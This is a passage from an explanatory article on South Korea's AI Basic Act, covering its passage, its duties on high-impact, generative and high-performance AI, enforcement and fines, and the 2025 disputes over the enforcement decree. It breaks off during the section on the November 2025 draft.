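# South Korea's AI Basic Act: passage, enforcement decree and first year in force

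## How the Act was passed and what kind of law it is

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general statute on artificial intelligence. Its full English title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024. The government promulgated it as Act No. 20676 on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act provides for national AI plans and public support for the AI industry. It also places duties on companies whose systems generate content, need very large amounts of computing power to train, or help decide matters such as hiring, lending and medical care. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) writes the detailed rules and enforces them.

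English-language writers use two names for the Act. The Korean word *gibonbeop* can mean "framework act" or, more literally, "basic act", according to a translator's note in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English version from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The Act drew attention abroad partly because only the European Union had a comparable law when it passed, and partly because it applies to foreign companies and requires the larger ones to appoint a representative in Korea. *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, published by the US government's export agency, the International Trade Administration, described the law as a pivotal development for American firms. According to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, no other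 country had put AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation into a single statute. ITIF saw a risk that a flaw in one part could undermine the others.

### Act, decree, notice and guidelines

A Korean framework act sets the direction for a whole policy field and leaves much of the detail to lower rules. The enforcement decree ranks directly below the act, and the president issues it with the cabinet, without a vote in the Assembly. The decree is binding, but it may only fill in what the act leaves open. Ministry notices rank below the decree and settle technical points that the act or decree leaves to a minister. Guidelines rank lowest and explain how officials interpret the rules, but they are not binding.

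Much of the AI Basic Act depends on these lower layers. The decree determines how much training computation brings a model under the safety duties, which foreign companies need a representative, and which defence systems fall outside the law. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, warned clients four days after the vote that the duties on risk management, explanation and human oversight would become concrete only in later notices and guidelines. A government agency published practical guidelines on the day the Act took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The Assembly decided in 2024 that companies would have duties, but it left MSIT to work out which companies many of those duties would apply to and how demanding they would be.

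### The 2023 draft

Korean lawmakers had been trying to write such a law for years. An AI industry promotion bill lapsed when the 20th Assembly ended in 2020, and the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, asked the Assembly to include rights protections in any successor bill, Asia Business Daily reported. Members of the 21st Assembly then filed 13 framework bills, the first in July 2020, according to Yang (양, 2025), *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of the Act and social security that draws on the Assembly's minutes.

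In February 2023 a subcommittee of the Assembly's science and ICT committee approved a text that merged seven bills. The Seoul law professor Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, describes its contents. Companies had to tell users when a product ran on "high-risk domain" AI, and had to take measures to make that AI safe and trustworthy. The label covered four groups of uses:

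- judging or scoring people in ways that significantly affect their rights and obligations;
- decisions by public agencies that affect citizens;
- analysis of biometric data for investigations or arrests;
- energy, drinking water, public health, medical devices, nuclear facilities and traffic.

The draft also contained a principle of "permit first, regulate later", under which new AI products could go to market before any restrictions applied to them. Digital rights groups attacked the draft. Their own account, *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), describes a subcommittee that hurried the text through with hardly any debate and a bill that placed no responsibilities on business. That last charge is overstated, given the duties that Park describes. The groups had a stronger case when they complained that the draft had no penalties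 and no remedies for people harmed by AI. Byoung-il Oh, president of the campaign group Jinbonet, made this point in an article for APC, an international network of such groups.

The Human Rights Commission took a similar position. In July 2023, according to Park, it asked for the bill to be brought closer to the EU's AI Act, which was still being negotiated. (Chang and colleagues give 21 August as the date of its recommendation to the Assembly's Speaker.) The commission wanted a wider list of high-risk uses, checks before release, powers to suspend dangerous systems, human rights impact assessments, stronger remedies and an independent regulator. It also wanted "permit first, regulate later" removed from the bill.

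Others thought the bill was already too European. Park, who had argued this himself in a newspaper column, reports the objection that the draft copied the EU's approach and ignored the Korean industry's ability to survive through innovation. The objection had some force because Naver and Kakao, two Korean internet companies, were building their own large models. Oh acknowledged that public opinion strongly favoured them.

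MSIT dropped the disputed principle but, according to Chang and colleagues, changed little else, and told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated" the critics' views. It then pressed for passage around the international AI summit that Seoul hosted in May 2024. The bill, which had critics on both sides, expired with the Assembly's term on 29 May 2024. Accounts differ on what stopped it. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer whom Andrews interviewed for *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, blamed concerns about generative AI and deepfakes. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* points to uncertainty around the general election of April 2024.

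### Nineteen bills and one vote

Members of the new Assembly began filing AI bills at once. They filed 21, and the science and ICT committee merged 19 of them. Shin & Kim list five of those 19 from the ruling People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two with sponsors from both sides.

Yang sorts the bills into those that mainly promoted industry, those that mainly protected rights, and mixtures of the two. Comparing these groups with Shin & Kim's list of sponsors shows that the division did not follow party lines. Bae Jun-young of the ruling party wrote one of the rights bills, and Chung Dong-young of the opposition wrote one of the promotion bills. The lack of a party split probably made the bills easier to merge, and may also explain why the result stayed close to the 2023 draft. According to Chang and colleagues, the ruling party's main bill, which all its members signed, differed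 little from that draft apart from dropping "permit first, regulate later".

The committee held a public hearing on 24 September 2024 and, after only two subcommittee meetings on the bills, approved the merged text on 26 November. The vote was unanimous, according to the law firm Yulchon. Members debated whether the title should refer to developing "the AI industry" or simply "AI", according to the minutes that Yang read. One member, Lee Hae-min, described the bills as a fight between a European model of regulation and an American model of promotion, and asked for balance. The final text has elements of both. Its definition of generative AI, for example, is based more on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI than on the EU's law. Civil society groups had written their own complete bill, but it reached the Assembly only as a petition on 3 December, a week after the committee's vote.

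That night President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached him on 14 December. Three days later the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews bills before they go to the full Assembly, took up the AI bill, and the crisis affected its debate over Article 4(2). The clause exempts AI developed or used for defence or national security and lets a presidential decree define which systems qualify. Kim Yong-min of the opposition Democratic Party said that lawmakers' locations had been tracked during the "insurrection" and asked whether the clause could cover such a use, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Another member, Lee Kun-tae, said the clause seemed to remove half of the Act's scope. An MSIT official replied that the EU's law also leaves out national security, and the minister, Yoo Sang-im,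 said that separate legislation could deal with defence. The clause stayed in the bill, although the comparison with Europe did not address Kim's objection to letting the executive set the limits of the exemption by decree.

At the same meeting, Park Jun-tae of the ruling party objected to MSIT's new power to investigate suspected violations because the original bills had not contained it, but the power stayed in the bill. A culture ministry official asked for the bill to require generative AI developers to disclose a list of their training data. Yoo answered that Han Duck-soo, then acting president, had settled that question the same morning. The bill did not include the requirement.

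On 26 December the full Assembly passed the Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. The parties had presented it as one of a set of "people's livelihood" bills, on which they could still agree during the crisis. The Assembly sent it to the government on 10 January 2025, and Choi Sang-mok, who had replaced Han as acting president, let it become law.

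The Act took effect a year after promulgation, whereas Korean statutes usually take effect after 20 days. On the day of the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT said it would prepare the enforcement decree and guidelines early in 2025.

### What the 43 articles contain

The Act has six chapters. The table follows the article titles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) and omits articles that the Assembly added later.

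| Chapter | Articles | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General provisions | 1–5 | Purpose, definitions, scope, relation to other laws |
| 2. Governance | 6–12 | National plan, presidential committee, policy centre, safety institute |
| 3. Technology and industry | 13–26 | Research, standards, training data, small firms, start-ups, skilled staff, exports, clusters, data centres |
| 4. Ethics and trust | 27–36 | Ethics principles, voluntary certification, duties on companies |
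| 5. Supplementary provisions | 37–41 | Funding, statistics, investigations |
| 6. Penalties | 42–43 | Criminal penalties and administrative fines |

Chapters 2 and 3, on strategy and promotion, make up 21 of the 43 articles. Only six, Articles 31 to 36, deal with the duties of companies, which cover transparency, the safety of the largest models, the identification, management and impact assessment of "high-impact" AI, and the representatives of foreign firms. The Act is 13 pages long, against 144 for the EU's law, by Yang's comparison. The number of articles is a crude measure of the burden on companies, because a single article on high-impact AI can mean months of work for them while one on export support requires nothing of them. Yang nevertheless concludes that the Act leans towards promotion and that its protection of basic rights is weak. ITIF approves of most of the strategy and promotion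 chapters but finds the duties too blunt and too broad.

Chapter 2 gives a legal basis to bodies that in some cases already existed. MSIT draws up a national AI plan every three years, and a National AI Committee approves it. The president chairs this committee, which has up to 45 members and a civilian majority. It had been running since September 2024, and a year later the government enlarged it and renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee. When the committee recommends changing a law or system, the responsible ministry must draw up a plan to do so. ITIF objects that this creates a master regulator with less expertise than the health, finance or transport ministries have in their own fields. Yang objects that outside members must be experts in AI, which leaves people affected by AI decisions, such as welfare claimants, without guaranteed representation.

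The Act also provides for an AI Policy Center to study social effects and future legal needs, and an AI Safety Institute to research risks and develop ways to test for them. The institute opened in November 2024, before the Act passed, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

The Act met only some of the Human Rights Commission's 2023 requests. Its definition of high-impact AI covers all four groups of uses that the Commission had listed as "high-risk", and the Assembly added the assessment of school pupils. MSIT can order a company to stop a violation. People affected by AI can file complaints, and the Act's basic principles include a right to an explanation where that is feasible. But Chang and colleagues point out that companies need only "make efforts" to assess the impact on human rights, and that the Act contains no specific remedies. The Act also bans no uses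 of AI. The government had argued that only the EU had such bans and that they could hold back the industry. There is no independent regulator. MSIT both promotes and polices the industry, and the rights groups doubt that it can police it well.

### First or second in the world

The Ministry of Science and ICT called the Act the second of its kind in the world, after the EU's. Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* calls Korea the first nation to pass a comprehensive AI law. Both claims can be defended because the EU is not a nation.

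South Korea was the second to pass a "horizontal" AI law, meaning one set of rules for all sectors, but the first to have all of it in force. The EU's law entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, and the original timetable put full application two years later. Korea's Act took effect as a whole on 22 January 2026. On that basis, Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the world's first fully implemented horizontal AI regime. "Fully implemented" somewhat overstates this, because fines were largely on hold when the Act took effect.

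## What the Act requires of companies

The duties in Articles 31 to 36 apply to "AI business operators", a term that includes public bodies as well as companies. Article 2(7) divides them into AI developers, which develop AI and provide it to others, and AI-using operators, which offer products or services that use a developer's AI. A company can be both. Anyone who only receives an AI product or service is a "user" and has none of these duties. The Act defines an "affected person" as someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights an AI product or service significantly affects, such as a patient or a job applicant.

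MSIT's guidelines, as Park explains, treat a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system on its patients as a user rather than an operator, and place the duties on the companies that built or sold the system. Under the EU's law, the hospital would have duties of its own. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) gives a similar example from film. A company that develops software to make actors look younger is an AI developer, a company that sells this as a service to studios is an AI-using operator, and the studio is a user. Park argues that the wording of Article 2(7) fits the hospital better than it fits a software reseller. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could agree with Park.

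### High-impact AI

An AI system is high-impact if it operates in a listed area and may also significantly affect, or endanger, human life, physical safety or basic rights. CSET's translation of Article 2(4) gives ten areas:

- energy supply;
- production of drinking water;
- systems for providing healthcare;
- medical devices, including digital ones;
- nuclear materials and facilities;
- analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests;
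- judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions;
- operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems;
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for services;
- assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school.

A presidential decree can add others.

MSIT's guideline sets criteria for each sector to determine whether the effect is significant. Human review matters in many of them, according to Eichen's article for the privacy association IAPP, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A system generally falls outside the category if a person with proper authority examines its output in substance and makes the final decision, but it probably falls inside if that person merely approves what the system recommends. Other factors include whether the decision makes a major change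 to someone's rights and whether the person could recover from the harm. For medical devices, human review does not count, and the answer depends on the device's class under a separate law on digital medical products.

These criteria narrow the category considerably. In January 2026 the government said that only self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above currently met them, according to the Korean news agency AJP. Level 4 vehicles need no human driver in the conditions they are built for. The government's statement appears to conflict with MSIT's own guideline, which, by Park's summary, also covers school examinations, certain railway systems and some loan reviews that AI significantly affects. None of these has to be fully automatic.

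Before providing a system, a company must check whether it is high-impact (Article 33). If the company cannot tell, it may send MSIT a description of the service and ask for confirmation. The request is optional, and a company that already considers its system high-impact can start complying without it, according to MSIT's guideline on operators' duties. The ministry may consult a specialist committee. Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* reported that the draft decree of November 2025 gave the ministry 30 days to reply. Eichen notes that the reply does not bind a court, so a company that relies on it still carries some legal risk.

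Article 34(1) requires providers of high-impact AI to manage risks, explain results, protect users, have people oversee the system and keep records. The explanation must cover the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and an outline of the training data, as far as technically feasible. The table, based on Eichen, shows how MSIT's guidelines divide these duties.

| Duty | AI developer | AI-using operator |
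|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce risks from design, data and training; give the records to operators | Track risks in actual use, including misuse and complaints |
| Explanation | Document how the system works and what data went into it | Set up and publish a procedure for giving users explanations |
| User protection | Build in error detection and an emergency stop; test for varied risks | Test in the real setting; handle complaints, objections and compensation |
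| Human oversight | Design when and how people can intervene | Give staff the tools and authority to override the system |
| Records | Keep evidence of the measures | Keep evidence of the measures |

The five duties are binding, but much of the detail on how to meet them is not. Article 34(2) lets MSIT publish specific measures and recommend that companies follow them. Under the guideline on operators' duties, a company may assign oversight to existing staff, nobody has to watch the system around the clock, and explanations can be detailed for results that seriously affect someone and general for minor ones. Article 27 of the decree is stricter and requires companies to keep their records for five years. They must also post their user protection plan and the main points of their risk and explanation plans at their premises or online, with the name and contact details of the person who oversees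 the system. They may leave trade secrets out of what they post.

The decree also tries to prevent duplicate work. If a developer has already taken the measures on risk, explanation and user protection, an AI-using operator that provides the system without significantly changing its function counts as having taken them too. Eichen does not read this as a complete exemption, because the operator must still build the developer's measures into its own procedures and add to them where its setting creates new risks. Under the guideline, the operator likewise still needs a risk plan but can adopt the developer's. The operator must still handle human oversight and records itself.

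Companies that comply with certain other laws are exempt from some or all of Article 34. The decree's list covers digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships, according to Park. The government counts only Level 4 self-driving cars as high-impact today, and their makers can meet at least part of Article 34 by following vehicle rules. If the government is right that no other product on the market qualifies, Article 34 adds little work for companies for now. That would change once companies sold systems that hire people or refuse loans without real human review.

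The requirement in Article 35 for a human rights impact assessment is weaker still, since companies need only "make efforts" to carry one out. A company that does one identifies the groups affected, works out which constitutional rights the system could harm and how badly, and records what it will do about the harm. It must pay attention to people who are especially vulnerable to AI. Park points out that a company that skips the assessment faces neither an order nor a fine. The main incentive is commercial, because public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed. Park also doubts that sellers can assess the impact well, because they never meet the patients or applicants concerned and would have to imagine how their customers might use the system.

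### Generative AI

Article 31 sets three transparency rules, which in practice apply to the company that provides the service to users. Article 31(1) requires advance notice that a product or service uses generative or high-impact AI. Article 31(2) requires a label showing that generative AI produced the output. Article 31(3) sets a stricter labelling rule for sound, images and video that people would find hard to tell from real ones. Most such fakes are also made with generative AI, so the two labelling rules largely overlap, which Park calls a drafting error.

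Under Article 23 of the decree, a company can give the notice in a contract, the terms of service or a manual, on the packaging or the screen, or on a sign where it offers the service.

The decree lets companies label ordinary output with either marks that people can perceive or marks that only software can read. Perceptible marks include a logo on a picture or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. Machine-readable marks include metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside its content, and digital watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the image or sound itself. A company that chooses a machine-readable mark must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech. According to Park, MSIT added this condition at the request of the chair of the Assembly's science and ICT committee. Park sees little point in telling people what they already know. The notice also doesn't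 help people who receive the file later, since they see neither the notice nor the hidden mark.

When AI output stays inside a service, companies can put the label in the user interface. For example, a chatbot can show a logo in the chat window, and a game can put "AI" in a character's name. Once users can download or share the output, the label must be on the output itself.

Realistic fakes must carry a label that people can clearly recognise, and a hidden mark does not satisfy the rule. The company must consider its main users' age and physical abilities. According to Shin & Kim, the label on a video must normally stay visible throughout, while a short statement at the beginning is enough for audio. Artistic and creative works have more freedom over the form of the notice. For example, it may appear before or after a film so that it does not spoil the viewing.

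According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the decree lifts some or all of the notice and labelling duties when the use of AI is already obvious, for instance from the product's name or the text on the screen, or when a company uses the AI only for its own internal business.

### High-performance AI

Article 32 deals with the most powerful systems. Article 24 of the decree sets three conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

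- its training used at least 10^26 operations in total;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or basic rights.

The figure of 10^26 is the total number of operations performed during training. Some accounts, including Eichen's, mistakenly give it as operations per second. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. It would need 100 billion such chips to perform 10^26 operations in one second.

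In Park's view, no Korean model reached the threshold in early 2026 and only a few American ones probably did. Park cites the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates 3.8 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. These estimates are not MSIT findings, and a model that reaches the computation threshold must still meet the other two conditions.

The developer of a qualifying system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send MSIT the results. Under the detailed requirements Eichen describes, a group independent of the development, business and marketing teams must assess the risks, and the developer must update its risk documents every quarter. The developer must report a safety incident to MSIT within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its initial response within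 seven days and report on the resolution within 15 days. It must file its safety documents within three months of determining that a system qualifies. Another company can become subject to these duties if it changes the system substantially, for example through fine-tuning (further training) that alters the system's risks.

### Foreign companies

The Act covers activity abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea (Article 4). Under Article 36 and Article 29 of the decree, an operator with no address or office in Korea must also appoint a domestic representative if any one of these applies:

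- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million);
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million);
- it had an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- MSIT has fined it for disobeying a suspension or corrective order.

Park describes the last condition more broadly, as any earlier fine under the Act, but both Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* limit it to disobeyed orders. The representative submits the safety results for high-performance AI, requests confirmation of high-impact status and helps the company carry out its high-impact duties. A foreign company below every threshold needs no representative but must still comply with the rest of the Act.

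### From investigation to fine

The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. MSIT can impose it directly for two breaches: failing to give advance notice under Article 31(1) and failing to appoint a domestic representative under Article 36.

For other breaches, an order to comply comes before any fine. Under Article 40, Shin & Kim explain, MSIT can investigate whether a company has labelled its output, met the safety duties for high-performance AI and taken the measures for high-impact AI. It can demand documents and inspect premises. If MSIT finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine under Article 43. *The Basic AI Act*, Venture Square's guide for start-ups, describes the same sequence.

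Sources disagree about the penalty for missing labels. PYMNTS, a business news site, cites a Reuters report that failing to label generative AI can bring a fine of up to 30 million won. But Shin & Kim list a corrective order as the penalty for a missing label and a fine as the penalty for missing notice. The law firm Cooley also leaves labels out of its list of finable breaches, though it adds refusing an inspection. The press account probably conflates the notice and label requirements. On Shin & Kim's account, a company that forgets its labels can be fined only if it disobeys MSIT's order to add them, whereas the Act gives a company that forgets the notice no such chance to correct the mistake. For now, MSIT is holding back fines and most investigations in both cases.

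### Example: a hiring tool

Suppose that a start-up builds a tool that scores job applications. It uses another company's general-purpose language model and sells the tool to employers.

The start-up is an AI-using operator because its product uses someone else's AI. If the tool is high-impact, the start-up is also a developer, because under MSIT's guideline on operators' duties, a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system has significantly changed the model's purpose. It then has the duties in both columns of the table above. The employers are users, and the applicants are affected persons.

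Hiring is a listed area, so a tool that rejects applicants on its own is high-impact, while one whose scores a recruiter weighs alongside the full application, with real authority to disagree, generally is not. The start-up has to decide whether its tool is high-impact before selling it, although much depends on how customers then use it. It could require human review in its contracts, but recruiters might still approve every score without checking it. It would be sensible for the start-up to ask MSIT for confirmation.

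If the tool is high-impact, the start-up must take all five measures in Article 34 and notify employers in advance, which it can do in the contract. It cannot rely on the model maker's compliance, because it has changed what the model is for. It may ask the model maker for the documents it needs, but the decree only requires a developer to try to cooperate. Park finds the guidelines unclear on whether the model maker has high-impact duties of its own. A reseller that sold the finished tool unchanged could rely on the start-up's measures on risk, explanation and user protection.

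If the tool is not high-impact, Article 34 does not apply. But a tool that writes summaries of applicants is still generative AI, so the start-up must give notice and label the summaries unless the use of AI is obvious.

The notice goes to the employer, not the applicants, and the user protection plan is also mainly for the employer. MSIT's guidelines recommend considering affected persons in that plan, but Park notes that the Act's wording does not support this and expects confusion.

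### Example: an image generator

A company that runs a website for turning written descriptions into pictures is an AI-using operator, and also a developer if it built the model itself. Its customers are users even if they sell the pictures.

The company first has to tell customers that the service uses generative AI. It can do so in the terms of service or on the screen, and may not need to if the service's name makes this obvious. As long as a picture stays on the website, a logo in the interface is enough to label it.

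When a customer downloads an AI-generated cartoon, the file needs a mark. The company can put a small logo on the picture, or it can record in the metadata that AI made it and show a line of text saying so when the customer downloads it.

A lifelike AI-generated picture of a politician in handcuffs must have a visible label. The company therefore has to separate realistic pictures from the rest, but the line between a polished illustration and a convincing photograph is unclear. Putting a visible label on every download would be safer, though customers may dislike it. If the picture is part of an artwork, the company can make the label less intrusive but cannot leave it out.

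The Act does not penalise a customer who then crops the label off and posts the picture, because its duties apply only to operators. Shin & Kim mention a bill that would impose labelling duties on people who publish advertisements, through a different law on information networks.

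## The 2025 dispute over the decree, delay and fines

On 15 January 2025, six days before the government promulgated the Act, the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it was drafting the enforcement decree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2025). Over the following year, companies pressed the ministry to delay or narrow the duties, while civil society groups complained that the drafts regulated almost nothing. The ministry changed little in the decree but made considerably larger concessions on enforcement.

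### Calls for delay

The Assembly's science and ICT committee held a public hearing on AI on 25 February. Park Seong-ho, chair of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked for the promotion measures to start first and for a grace period of two to three years on the duties. He argued that Korea would be the first country to enforce such a law in full, and that starting with the regulation would burden the whole industry. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* also reported criticism that Article 40 would let officials visit a company's premises solely because of a complaint, which a competitor might file in bad faith. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, objected that nobody could be sure what "high-impact" and "significant impact" meant.

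In April, Hwang Jung-a and other lawmakers from the Democratic Party, the largest in the Assembly, proposed a bill to postpone Articles 31 to 35 for three years, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). The duties in those articles would then have started in January 2029. The rest of the Act would have taken effect on time, including Article 36, which requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative. Hwang feared that early regulation would make Korea lose its chance to become a leading AI power.

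Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party became president in June, but his election did not help the bill. Hwang told Choonsik Yoo for *AI law revision may not proceed quickly* (2025) that the Assembly was unlikely to review it soon because the new government had not settled its AI policy. The change of government probably also slowed the decree. MSIT had planned to finish it by the end of June, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, but did not present an official draft until September.

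The new government seemed at first to favour a real delay. At a confirmation hearing on 14 July, Bae Kyung-hoon, the nominee for science minister and a former head of LG's AI research institute, supported amending the Act to suspend fines (Yoo, *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*, 2025). By mid-August the government appeared to lean towards suspending some or all of the duties as well, for a few years. Companies welcomed the idea, but many told Yoo that they still worried about legal costs and wanted clearer rules sooner (*Grace period in South Korea AI law may only have limited impact*, 2025).

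### The September drafts

MSIT presented its draft decree to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September. More than 80 outside experts had worked on the rules, and the ministry had held 74 meetings, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The same day, the government ruled out suspending the duties and offered a grace period on fines instead, as Yoo reported in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* (2025).

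On 17 September the ministry released the rest of the package, two draft notices and five draft guidelines. Officials said at a briefing that they would impose no fines for at least a year, and that this period might vary by industry and company size. They could still investigate companies and issue corrective orders, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

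### Operators, users and labels

Two American trade groups sent MSIT detailed objections in October. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) argued that the term "AI business operator" covered too many kinds of company. It wanted a clearer distinction between companies that develop a system and those that build it into a service, and a definition of "user" limited to the person who finally receives the product. But the Act itself defines both terms, and a decree cannot change those definitions.

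MSIT's draft guideline on transparency dealt with part of this problem. It placed the notice and labelling duties on the company that provides the finished product or service to users, so a company that only supplied the underlying model had neither duty. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, called this a very important step forward. CCIA wanted the same rule in the binding decree.

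In December BSA also asked for the duty to label realistic fakes to fall on whoever publishes them, because the maker of a tool cannot see how its customers use the output. BSA argued that toolmakers would otherwise label everything to be safe, and people would stop paying attention to labels. Start-ups had raised a related problem in April. A company selling AI video-editing software would have to tell a film studio about the AI, but the studio would not have to tell its audience. The start-ups feared that they would be held liable if a studio removed the label.

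MSIT kept the duty on the company that directly provides the AI product or service. It said users have no such duty because they only receive what the company provides, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The start-ups and BSA had identified a real gap, since the person who shows a fake to the public is often the only one who knows how it will appear. But Article 31 places the duties on operators, so only the Assembly could have closed the gap.

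BSA also wanted an exception for small edits that don't change the content's meaning, such as adjusting brightness or blurring a number plate. The EU's law has a similar exception. MSIT's draft had no such exception, but it allowed the ministry to add exceptions later by notice.

BSA also asked MSIT to remove a concession to business. The drafts let an AI-using operator rely on the developer's measures for all of Article 34(1) if it had not significantly changed the system. BSA objected that almost every business customer adjusts or fine-tunes the systems it buys, and that nobody could tell how much adjustment would count as significant. It added that a developer cannot supervise a system on a customer's behalf. MSIT kept the clause but made the operator responsible for human oversight and records, which answers BSA's last point.

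### Computing power and paperwork

CCIA, BSA and ITIF opposed using training computation to decide which systems fall under the safety duties. BSA argued that computation is not directly related to risk and that technical progress would soon make any threshold outdated. CCIA cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it said performed about as well as models above the threshold but used far less computation.

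CCIA acknowledged that the safety duties were not strict and resembled what the industry already did voluntarily. It was more concerned that a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover American developers but not their Korean and Chinese competitors. CCIA thought this might breach Korea's commitments under world trade rules and its free trade agreement with the United States.

The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defended the threshold of 10^26 operations by citing the same threshold in American rules, including California's law on frontier AI. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so adopting it would have covered more American models. The ministry told reporters in September that no model had yet reached 10^26 operations, although Epoch AI estimated that two American models had exceeded that level.

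MSIT could not have dropped the test, because Article 32 of the Act makes training computation the criterion and leaves only the number to the decree. ITIF therefore asked the Assembly to remove the threshold and have the AI Safety Institute test systems after release, monitor failures and publish the results. CCIA got a smaller change that was within the ministry's power. In September, a draft notice contained the other two conditions for the safety duties, on state-of-the-art technology and broad risk. CCIA asked MSIT to put them in the decree, and the final decree contains all three conditions.

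ITIF also criticised the duties on high-impact AI in Articles 33 to 35, arguing that a company can assess itself, write the plans and keep the records without making its system any safer. It proposed that each ministry set measurable performance standards for AI in its own field, and that Korea's national measurement institute design the tests. This would suit a diagnostic tool, whose error rate doctors can measure. A standard for fair hiring decisions would be harder to set, because experts disagree about what to measure. MSIT kept the duties the Assembly had written, but tried to reduce the paperwork by accepting compliance with certain other laws in their place.

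### The burden on start-ups

Start-ups were mostly worried about investigations. One founder or employee at MSIT's April meeting said a single malicious complaint could destroy a start-up, because it would have no legal team and would have to take people off other work. In response, the ministry's draft decree allowed officials to decline to investigate if they already had enough evidence, or if someone had complained for private gain or to obstruct official work.

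The first exception does little to help a company, since the ministry would already have its evidence. The second is more useful, but BSA found it unclear how officials would judge a complainant's motives. BSA asked the ministry to investigate only on reasonable grounds and to get a court's permission before entering premises. The ministry answered at the September briefing that existing laws on administrative investigations and civil petitions already provided the standards.

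MSIT also planned to subsidise testing, certification and impact assessments, and to offer expert advice. By January, companies could get that advice by asking questions anonymously at a help desk staffed by people who had worked on the rules.

Concern about the burden on smaller firms continued into December, as The Korea Times' *AI law set to be implemented next month amid biz concerns* (2025) reported. The Startup Alliance, which supports Korean start-ups, surveyed 101 AI start-ups and found that only two, or about 2%, had a plan for responding to the Act. The result suggests that very few were ready, but it is weak evidence of how heavy the burden was. A "response plan" could mean a full compliance programme or just a decision about where to put a label, and a start-up whose product is neither generative nor high-impact has little to plan for. The government had also not yet issued the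 final decree, so no company could have completed its preparations.

### The case that the decree was too weak

Civil society groups called the regulation in the same drafts "virtually non-existent", according to *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025). The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min had made a more detailed case in September. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min (2025) accused the ministry of postponing the consequences of breaking the law and reducing the number of companies it applied to. Min argued that few models would reach the computation threshold, few foreign companies would need a representative, and the maximum fine was too small to deter anyone. Min concluded that Korea would have to rely on its data protection law to regulate AI.

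Some of Min's claims go too far. Min described the grace period as lasting several years, but MSIT had not yet fixed its length. Min also wrote that companies using another firm's AI would not need to take separate measures, which is not true under the final rules. Min's point about high-impact AI is stronger, because the Act allows the decree to add new areas to the list and MSIT added none. The Human Rights Commission had asked for a wider list of high-risk uses in 2023, so the ministry knew of the demand and could have met at least some of it.

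MSIT's stated principle was to regulate only as much as necessary. Kim Kyung-man, the official in charge of AI policy, told reporters in January that Korea was taking an untried path and wanted to start from the minimum that countries had discussed internationally. This explains the ministry's caution, but it does not answer the objection that people harmed by AI would have little protection in the meantime. The decree could not have met all the critics' demands, though, because the Act itself sets the low fines and lacks specific remedies.

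### From the November draft to the final decree

MSIT published the formal draft on 12 November and took comments until 22 December. This draft tightened the labelling rules by adding the notice that users must now receive at least once. Under the September draft, a machine-readable mark had been enough for ordinary AI output.

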